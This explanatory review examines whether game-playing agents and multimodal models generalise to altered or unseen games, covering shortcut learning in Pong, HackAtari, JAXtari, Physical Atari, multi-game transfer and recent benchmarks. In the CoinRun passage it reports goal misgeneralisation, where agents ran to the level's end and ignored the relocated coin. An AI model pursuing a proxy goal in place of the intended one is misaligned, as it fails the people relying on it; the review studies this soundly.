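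Machine learning researchers call this a shortcut, meaning a cue that works in training only because it happens to coincide with what matters. The score isn't enough to detect it, because both cues lead to the same actions in the ordinary game. Neither are importance maps, which highlight the parts of the screen that affect a network's decision. In Pong they highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks reassuring but doesn't show how the network uses each of them. Finding that out requires an experiment that separates the two cues.

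IMPALA lost only 3 points against the lazy opponent, so the shortcut is common but avoidable. In ordinary Pong, IMPALA scored 9 and DQN scored 19, so those scores alone would have made DQN look like the better player.

### Training on generated levels

Researchers can design a game that generates new levels automatically, instead of altering a finished one. They then train the agent on one set of levels and test it on another, just as they would test an image classifier on images it wasn't trained on. The difference between the agent's scores on the two sets is called the generalisation gap.

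Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI built CoinRun, a platform game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin, to test whether trained agents cope with new levels. Their later collection, Procgen, has 16 games that vary the layout of the levels and the look of the backgrounds and objects. Agents trained on few levels overfitted strongly in almost all the games. In some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. An Atari game, by comparison, may have only a handful of levels, and a weak agent may never get past the first.

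Training on thousands of levels does not help if they all contain the same coincidence. CoinRun normally puts the coin at the end of the level, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward, and, as with the opponent's paddle in Pong, agents cannot learn from training which one matters. Delfosse and colleagues recount that when other researchers moved the coin in 2022, agents ran to the end without collecting it. The agents could still run and jump well but pursued the wrong goal, a failure known as goal misgeneralisation.

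Researchers have run similar tests in Doom, since they can easily give it new maps and textures. Lample and Chaplot's agent could fight on unseen maps, and Dosovitskiy and Koltun's coped far better with unfamiliar walls after training on many different textures. LevDoom, a benchmark from 2022, groups altered ViZDoom scenarios by difficulty, and popular learning algorithms did badly on them.

### Which remedies help?

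More varied training is the best-supported way to help agents cope with changed games. Witty and colleagues found that starting every training game with 50 random actions, which bring the agent to more varied positions, almost doubled its reward in altered versions of Amidar. Longer training mostly gives the agent more practice at what it already does, and it slightly reduced scores in the altered versions.

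Image augmentation adds variety by training the network on randomly cropped, shifted or recoloured copies of each screen. RAD, an augmentation method from 2020, improved scores on unseen levels in several Procgen games. Augmentation should help most with changes in appearance. It can't easily remove the Pong shortcut, because the opponent's paddle stays level with the ball in a shifted or recoloured copy.

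Another remedy is to give the agent a list of objects instead of an image, so that colour changes have little effect. When the player in Boxing turned red, a PPO agent that received ordinary screens fell from 99 points to −1, while one that received masks marking the objects' positions fell only from 94 to 80. The most stable agents in the 2025 tests were SCoBots, which choose actions with a decision tree based on the properties of objects. They lost less than 30% in 9 of the 15 games.

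Rule changes still caused large losses for most object-based agents. They had also learned to follow the opponent in Pong, since an agent that sees the ball and the paddle as separate objects must still learn which one to watch. Similarly, when Kansky and colleagues gave A3C extra information about the shapes on the screen, its average score with the raised paddle rose to 11.1, still far below the Schema Network's 41.4. This suggests that the Schema Network's advantage came largely from learning rules and planning with them, though A3C's short training makes this uncertain.

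To make it practical to produce enough variation, Delfosse and colleagues rewrote 45 Atari games in *JAXtari* so that researchers can edit the code directly. HackAtari can only change what the console keeps in its memory. For instance, it can remove the monkeys from Kangaroo but can't move the ladders, because their positions aren't stored there. JAXtari can do both. It also runs thousands of games at once on a graphics processor, so a PPO agent can train from pixels for 100 million steps in about half an hour on average.

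The group trained PPO on 15 unmodified games and tested it on altered versions of them. Most changes lowered the scores, including some that only replaced the images of objects or made the game simpler. The agents trained without sticky actions and for only 10 million steps, so they may be more fragile than those in the 2025 study. Some of JAXtari's modifications also change the goal, for example by punishing the agent for shooting, so an agent that has learned to shoot will lose points. The group warns that not every modification is a meaningful test of generalisation.

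JAXtari could make it practical to train agents on many versions of a game at once, an approach supported by the results from Amidar, Procgen and Doom. The experiments so far test only agents trained on the unmodified games, so they do not show whether such training would remove the shortcuts.

### A real joystick and a real delay

In ALE, the game waits while the agent chooses an action. In *Physical Atari*, Javed, Modayil and colleagues (2026) at Keen Technologies let the game keep running. They built a robot that moves an ordinary Atari joystick, with a camera pointed at a small screen showing the game. The agent doesn't need coloured markers to find the ball or the enemies, but printed-style tags on the display mark the edges of the picture and show the reward.

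About 165 milliseconds pass between a change on the screen and the joystick's response, excluding the time the network takes to choose an action. That is about ten emulator frames, or two and a half of the agent's decisions. Sticky actions, by comparison, delay a new action by less than 6 milliseconds on average. Because the screen does not yet show the effect of the latest actions, the network also receives a summary of the agent's recent actions.

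The agents learned from scratch, directly on the robot. They improved within five and a half hours of play in each of the six games the group tried, including Pong, Seaquest and Ms. Pac-Man. The group repeated each experiment at least four times, for a total of about 145 hours, and never had to step in.

The researchers then moved trained agents to a second robot and joystick built to the same design. Scores fell in all six games, most of all where timing mattered. In Pong, the agent moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The games were unchanged, and the two machines had only tiny mechanical differences. In two games, the researchers let the agents keep learning on the second robot, and their scores improved.

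Javed and colleagues did not test agents trained in the ordinary emulator, so it is unknown how a standard DQN would cope with the camera and the delay. It would probably perform much worse, because an emulator differs from a robot much more than two robots of the same design differ from each other.

### "The agents were never trained for this"

Defenders of the original results can reply that these tests are unfair. DQN's task was to learn a game from its screen and score, and the researchers never rewarded it for playing a different version. Following the opponent is a good way to win ordinary Pong. HackAtari's 2024 experiments help to judge this reply because they include PPO agents trained directly on the altered games. All the PPO agents trained for 10 million frames, and the human scores are averages over at least three people.

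| Altered game | PPO, ordinary game | Same agent, altered game | PPO trained on the altered game | People, ordinary game | People, altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Boxing, only one arm | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Freeway, black cars | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
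| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

In the first five games, the reply is right about the learning method. PPO learned the altered version about as well as the ordinary one, or better, so the method could learn it and the network could play it. The failure came from the particular policy that PPO had learned from the ordinary game. These tests do not contradict the original claim for DQN that one method can learn many games.

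Kangaroo and Donkey Kong are different, because even agents trained on the easier versions scored nothing. In Kangaroo, the player has to climb to a baby at the top of the screen but can also earn points by punching monkeys. With the monkeys gone, the agent had to find the remaining rewards by exploring, and it never did. Its 1,838 points in the ordinary game had masked its inability to complete the level. The zero is therefore due to an exploration problem that already existed in the ordinary game, and is little evidence of how well agents adapt to change.

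The reply does not support broader claims about what the agents understand. Mnih and colleagues wrote in 2015 that agents facing real-world complexity must "generalize past experience to new situations". A DQN that learns to cross a road with moving traffic but can't cross one with stationary cars has not generalized in this way, whatever its score. The people in these studies had not trained on the altered versions either, although they already knew about balls, roads and walls from a lifetime of experience.

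Someone who only wants the highest score in one fixed game can ignore the gap, but someone who wants to use the same policy on a second robot may do better to let the agent keep learning, as Javed and colleagues did. A fairer comparison with people would also give the agents 15 minutes to learn the altered game before counting their scores.

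## Can an agent trained on some games play others?

A network that cannot cross the road in Freeway once the cars have stopped is unlikely to manage a different game. Researchers often describe game-playing agents as "general", which can mean several things. DQN was a general learning method, but it trained a new network for each of its 49 games. A multi-game agent is a single network that plays all the games it was trained on. Transfer is a stronger claim, that training on some games helps a network play, or at least learn, a game it has never seen.

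### One network for many games

Training one network on several games at once is harder than training a separate network for each game. An update that helps in Pong changes weights that the network also uses in Seaquest, and a game with frequent rewards can dominate the training.

In *Policy Distillation* (2015), Rusu, Colmenarejo and colleagues at DeepMind avoided part of this problem by training an ordinary DQN on each game first. A new network, the student, then learned to imitate these teachers. For each stored screen, the program turns the teacher's Q-values $q^T$ into probabilities and trains the student to match them:

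$$L = \sum_a p_a \ln \frac{p_a}{\pi(a)}, \qquad p_a = \frac{e^{q^T_a/\tau}}{\sum_b e^{q^T_b/\tau}}$$

Here $\pi(a)$ is the student's probability for action $a$, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which the group set to 0.01. Q-values for different actions are often almost equal, and a low temperature exaggerates the differences. If a teacher's Q-values for two actions are 2.00 and 2.05, a temperature of 1 gives the better action a probability of 51%, while a temperature of 0.01 gives it 99%. The student therefore learns which action to take and doesn't have to reproduce each game's scale of values.

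A single student network trained on ten games kept about 89% of its teachers' performance on average. But it had a separate output layer for each game, and the program selected which one to use.

In 2018, IMPALA's developers trained one network on all 57 Atari games at once, without teacher networks. Its median human-normalised score was 60%, while separate IMPALA networks, each trained on one game, reached 192%. Later that year another DeepMind group raised the multi-game median to 111% with PopArt, which rescales each game's training targets so that no game outweighs the others. Much of the gap therefore came from differences in reward size between games rather than from limited network capacity.

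Two systems from 2022 learned from recordings. Google's multi-game decision transformer learns to predict what comes next in a sequence of screens, returns and actions, much as a language model predicts the next word. During play, it chooses actions that would go with a high return. One network reached roughly human level over 41 games, comparable to a collection of single-game agents. DeepMind's Gato learned 604 tasks with the same weights, including captioning images and controlling a robot arm. It matched or beat the human reference in 23 of 51 Atari games, but the single-game agents that had produced its training data still played better. A version trained only on Atari beat the human reference in 44 games, so training on the other tasks seems to have made Gato worse at Atari, at least at that size.

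A network that plays 57 games may have learned a nearly separate policy for each one. Researchers have to test it on a new game to find out whether anything it learned transfers.

### Does earlier training speed up learning?

*Actor-Mimic* (2015), by Parisotto, Ba and Salakhutdinov, also trained one network to imitate several DQNs, then used its weights as the starting point for learning seven new games. Learning was clearly faster in Breakout, Video Pinball and Star Gunner. The researchers suggested that training on Pong had helped with the first two, since they also involve keeping a ball in play and the network could reuse its filters for finding the ball. In the other games the benefit was smaller or absent.

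Starting from old weights has a drawback, because learning the new game overwrites the old ones. Progressive networks, which Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues introduced in 2016, freeze the trained network and add a second one, called a column, beside it. Each layer of the new column receives the output of its own previous layer and of the corresponding layer in every older column:

$$h_i^{(k)} = f\Big(W_i^{(k)} h_{i-1}^{(k)} + \sum_{j<k} U_i^{(k:j)} h_{i-1}^{(j)}\Big)$$

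Here, $h_i^{(k)}$ is the output of layer $i$ in column $k$, $W$ and $U$ are the weights that training adjusts, and $f$ replaces negative values with zero. The new column can use old features that help and learn to ignore the rest. The agent keeps its ability to play old games, but the network grows with every game it learns.

"Progressive Neural Networks" (2016) trained networks on Pong, River Raid and Seaquest, then reused their features in new networks for 12 other Atari games. The earlier training helped in eight of these games and hurt in two, while ordinary fine-tuning of the old weights helped in only five. Researchers call it negative transfer when earlier training hurts. One plausible cause is that the old features work well enough early on that the network keeps relying on them instead of learning better ones.

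Larger networks have given mixed results. Google's group trained its decision transformer without five games, including Pong and Space Invaders, and then fine-tuned it on a small amount of recorded play from each. It learned more from these recordings than networks that started from scratch. But when Gato's developers held back Boxing, a network with random initial weights learned the game better than any of the pretrained ones. They suspected that Boxing looked too different from the training data.

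In all these experiments the network still had to practise the new game or learn from recordings of it. This is unsurprising, because a screen doesn't show what the fire button does or which objects are worth points. Even a faithful copy of a familiar game can be too different for a trained agent to play without more training. Delfosse and colleagues did not expect policies to carry over directly between the original Atari games and their rebuilt versions.

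### Models that can read the rules

Multimodal models, which learn mainly from text and images, can receive a game's rules in words. In *Atari-GPT* (2024), Waytowich, White and colleagues gave such models Atari screens and asked them to choose actions, without training them on the games. The models of the time played poorly.

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested for transfer on the same seven games. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, on two simple tasks. In one, it steered a snake towards apples while competing with another snake. In the other, it judged whether an object had turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The model received an image and a text description in both tasks. The trained model and the original then each played 1,000 steps of each Atari game from the screen, with a written prompt.

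| Game | Original model | After training on the two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 85 | 280 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 670 | 1,370 |
| Seaquest | 60 | 80 |
| Alien | 450 | 540 |
| Frogger | 5 | 7 |
| Breakout | 9 | 0 |
| Pong | −26 | −26 |
| Total | 1,253 | 2,251 |

Both versions have the same general knowledge, including whatever the original model had learned about Atari, so any real difference between them must come from the extra training. Xie and colleagues describe the result as nearly double the reward, but that total adds up raw scores from games with very different scales, and Ms. Pac-Man supplies 700 of the 998 extra points. Some transfer to Ms. Pac-Man is believable, because steering through a maze to collect dots resembles steering a snake towards apples. In the two games that depend on hitting a moving ball, the extra training either didn't help or made the results worse.

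### Current tests on Atari and Doom

*AtariBench*, from November 2026, tests newer models on 20 Atari games. The model receives recent screens, short text messages about points and lost lives, and a prompt that explains the game and its controls. The game pauses while the model chooses one to ten actions, each lasting a tenth of a second. Because the prompt includes the rules and the games are famous, knowledge from training data could also help the model.

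Random play ranked near the bottom, so the models had some ability to play without practice. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best of the models. But reinforcement learning agents trained separately on each game came first in 14 of the 16 games that had such agents.

The researchers asked the models questions about short sequences of screens to find the weakness. Most models recognised objects well, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 100%. No model scored above 74% on questions about which way something was moving. In Breakout, one Gemini model described the ball as moving down and to the right when it was moving down and to the left, and sent the paddle the wrong way. More reasoning didn't reliably help.

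Earlier screens could also mislead the models. The researchers took 28 turns in which a model had probably misjudged where objects were and asked the model again. The models made such an error in 11 cases when given the full history and in 3 when given only the current screen. Unlike these models, DQN had practised each game, which is how it learned to read motion from its stacked screens.

This weakness may already be shrinking, since a newer model, GPT-5.6-Sol, answered 93% of the motion questions correctly. But the researchers used it only to judge the other models' mistakes, not to play the games, which is harder than answering questions about a ball's motion.

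The evidence for Doom is much weaker. Golchinfar and colleagues gave language models the screen only as text, along with a grid of distances, and the models made each decision with no memory of earlier ones. The prompt included the game's name and the available actions but no instruction to kill enemies, although the test scored the models on kills. The models may well have learned from their training data that the goal in Doom is to kill enemies.

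The paper attributes the models' poor results partly to their slowness, although the game may have paused while they chose their actions. Nemotron-120B survived 88 steps on average and took 8.9 seconds per decision. If each step was one decision, it spent about 13 minutes choosing actions in a game that lasts at most one minute.

### Broader collections of games

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 170 tasks in 34 browser games, including versions of Breakout, Pac-Man and Wolfenstein 3D. The models received screenshots and written rules. The game paused between actions, and each task allowed 100 actions. Many of the games are well known, so the models could have been trained on material about them.

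The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, covered 41.9% of the distance to the targets on average and reached 21.2% of them. A student who had never seen the tasks managed 64.1% and 55.3%, and a second student who had studied the rules and practised the controls did better. Two students are a small sample, and all the models now have successors, so the pattern across games is more informative than these scores. Models did comparatively well in puzzles such as 2048 and Minesweeper, and badly in games that require little planning but good timing, such as Breakout.

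In a separate version, the game keeps running while the model chooses its next action. The two Qwen models tested in this version took 2.4 to 6.4 seconds per action and made about as much progress as they did when the game paused. Ouyang and colleagues warn against comparing the two sets of scores, because the same number of actions covers more game time when the game doesn't pause.

A model can avoid the timing problem by writing a program that reads the state of the game and chooses the actions, so the game doesn't have to wait for the model. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (2026) tested 13 models this way on 16 games, and the average joint score was only 0.155. The main obstacle was turning partial information into good decisions, rather than recognising what was on the screen.

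Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues (2026), in *SPEEDRUNBENCH*, measured how fast models could finish levels or reach goals in nine games. In one setting, where the model chooses actions from screenshots while the game runs, three models won the first gym badge in Pokémon Blue: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-Sol and Grok 4.6. Winning the badge takes many minutes of connected play, far longer than anything in *AtariBench*. Opus 5 was the fastest of the three, taking 160,021 frames, while the human record is about 40,435.

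In the other settings, the model edits a complete list of button presses without having to look at the screen. The program replays the list from the start, and the model gets back whether it reached the goal and how quickly. When the model could also test up to 200 lists before each submission, the results came close to human records. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got within 7% of the record in a level of SuperTux, an open-source platform game. GLM 5.2 got within 3% in a level of Super Mario Land after testing about 220,000 lists.

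These solutions are impressive, but each is an open-loop policy, a fixed sequence of actions like those the Brute memorised on Atari. The model also searched for each solution in the same game on which it was scored. The result shows that the model can improve a solution through trial and error, but it is little evidence that the model could play another level by responding to what happens in it.

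### Prior knowledge or transferred skill?

A multimodal model that plays a platform game well may be using jumping skills learned from other games, or it may have been trained on a guide to that game. It is hard to tell which, because nobody outside the company that trained the model knows exactly what its training data contained. Old games are an especially poor test because the web has many manuals, maps and recorded playthroughs for them.

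Fujinuma and colleagues tried to measure the effect by comparing Pokémon with Tuxemon, a similar but little-known open-source game. Ten models received a working list of inputs for each game and tried to shorten it. All ten found at least a slight improvement in Pokémon, but four never produced a list that reached the first gym in Tuxemon. That could reflect familiarity with Pokémon. But the two largest improvements, 6.9% and 5.9%, came in Tuxemon, and none in Pokémon exceeded 1%.

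The models' rankings in the two games were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.18. The researchers consider this consistent with popular games being in the training data. The correlation is weak evidence, because there were only ten models, the differences between them in Pokémon were tiny, and the two starting lists may have left different amounts of room for improvement.

Someone who just wants a program that can attempt an unfamiliar game may not care where the ability comes from. A general model that reads the rules and beats random play on its first try can do something DQN could not, but this doesn't show that practice at one game improves play in another. Testing that requires comparing the same model trained with and without the extra games, as Xie and colleagues did, preferably on games made after its training data were collected.
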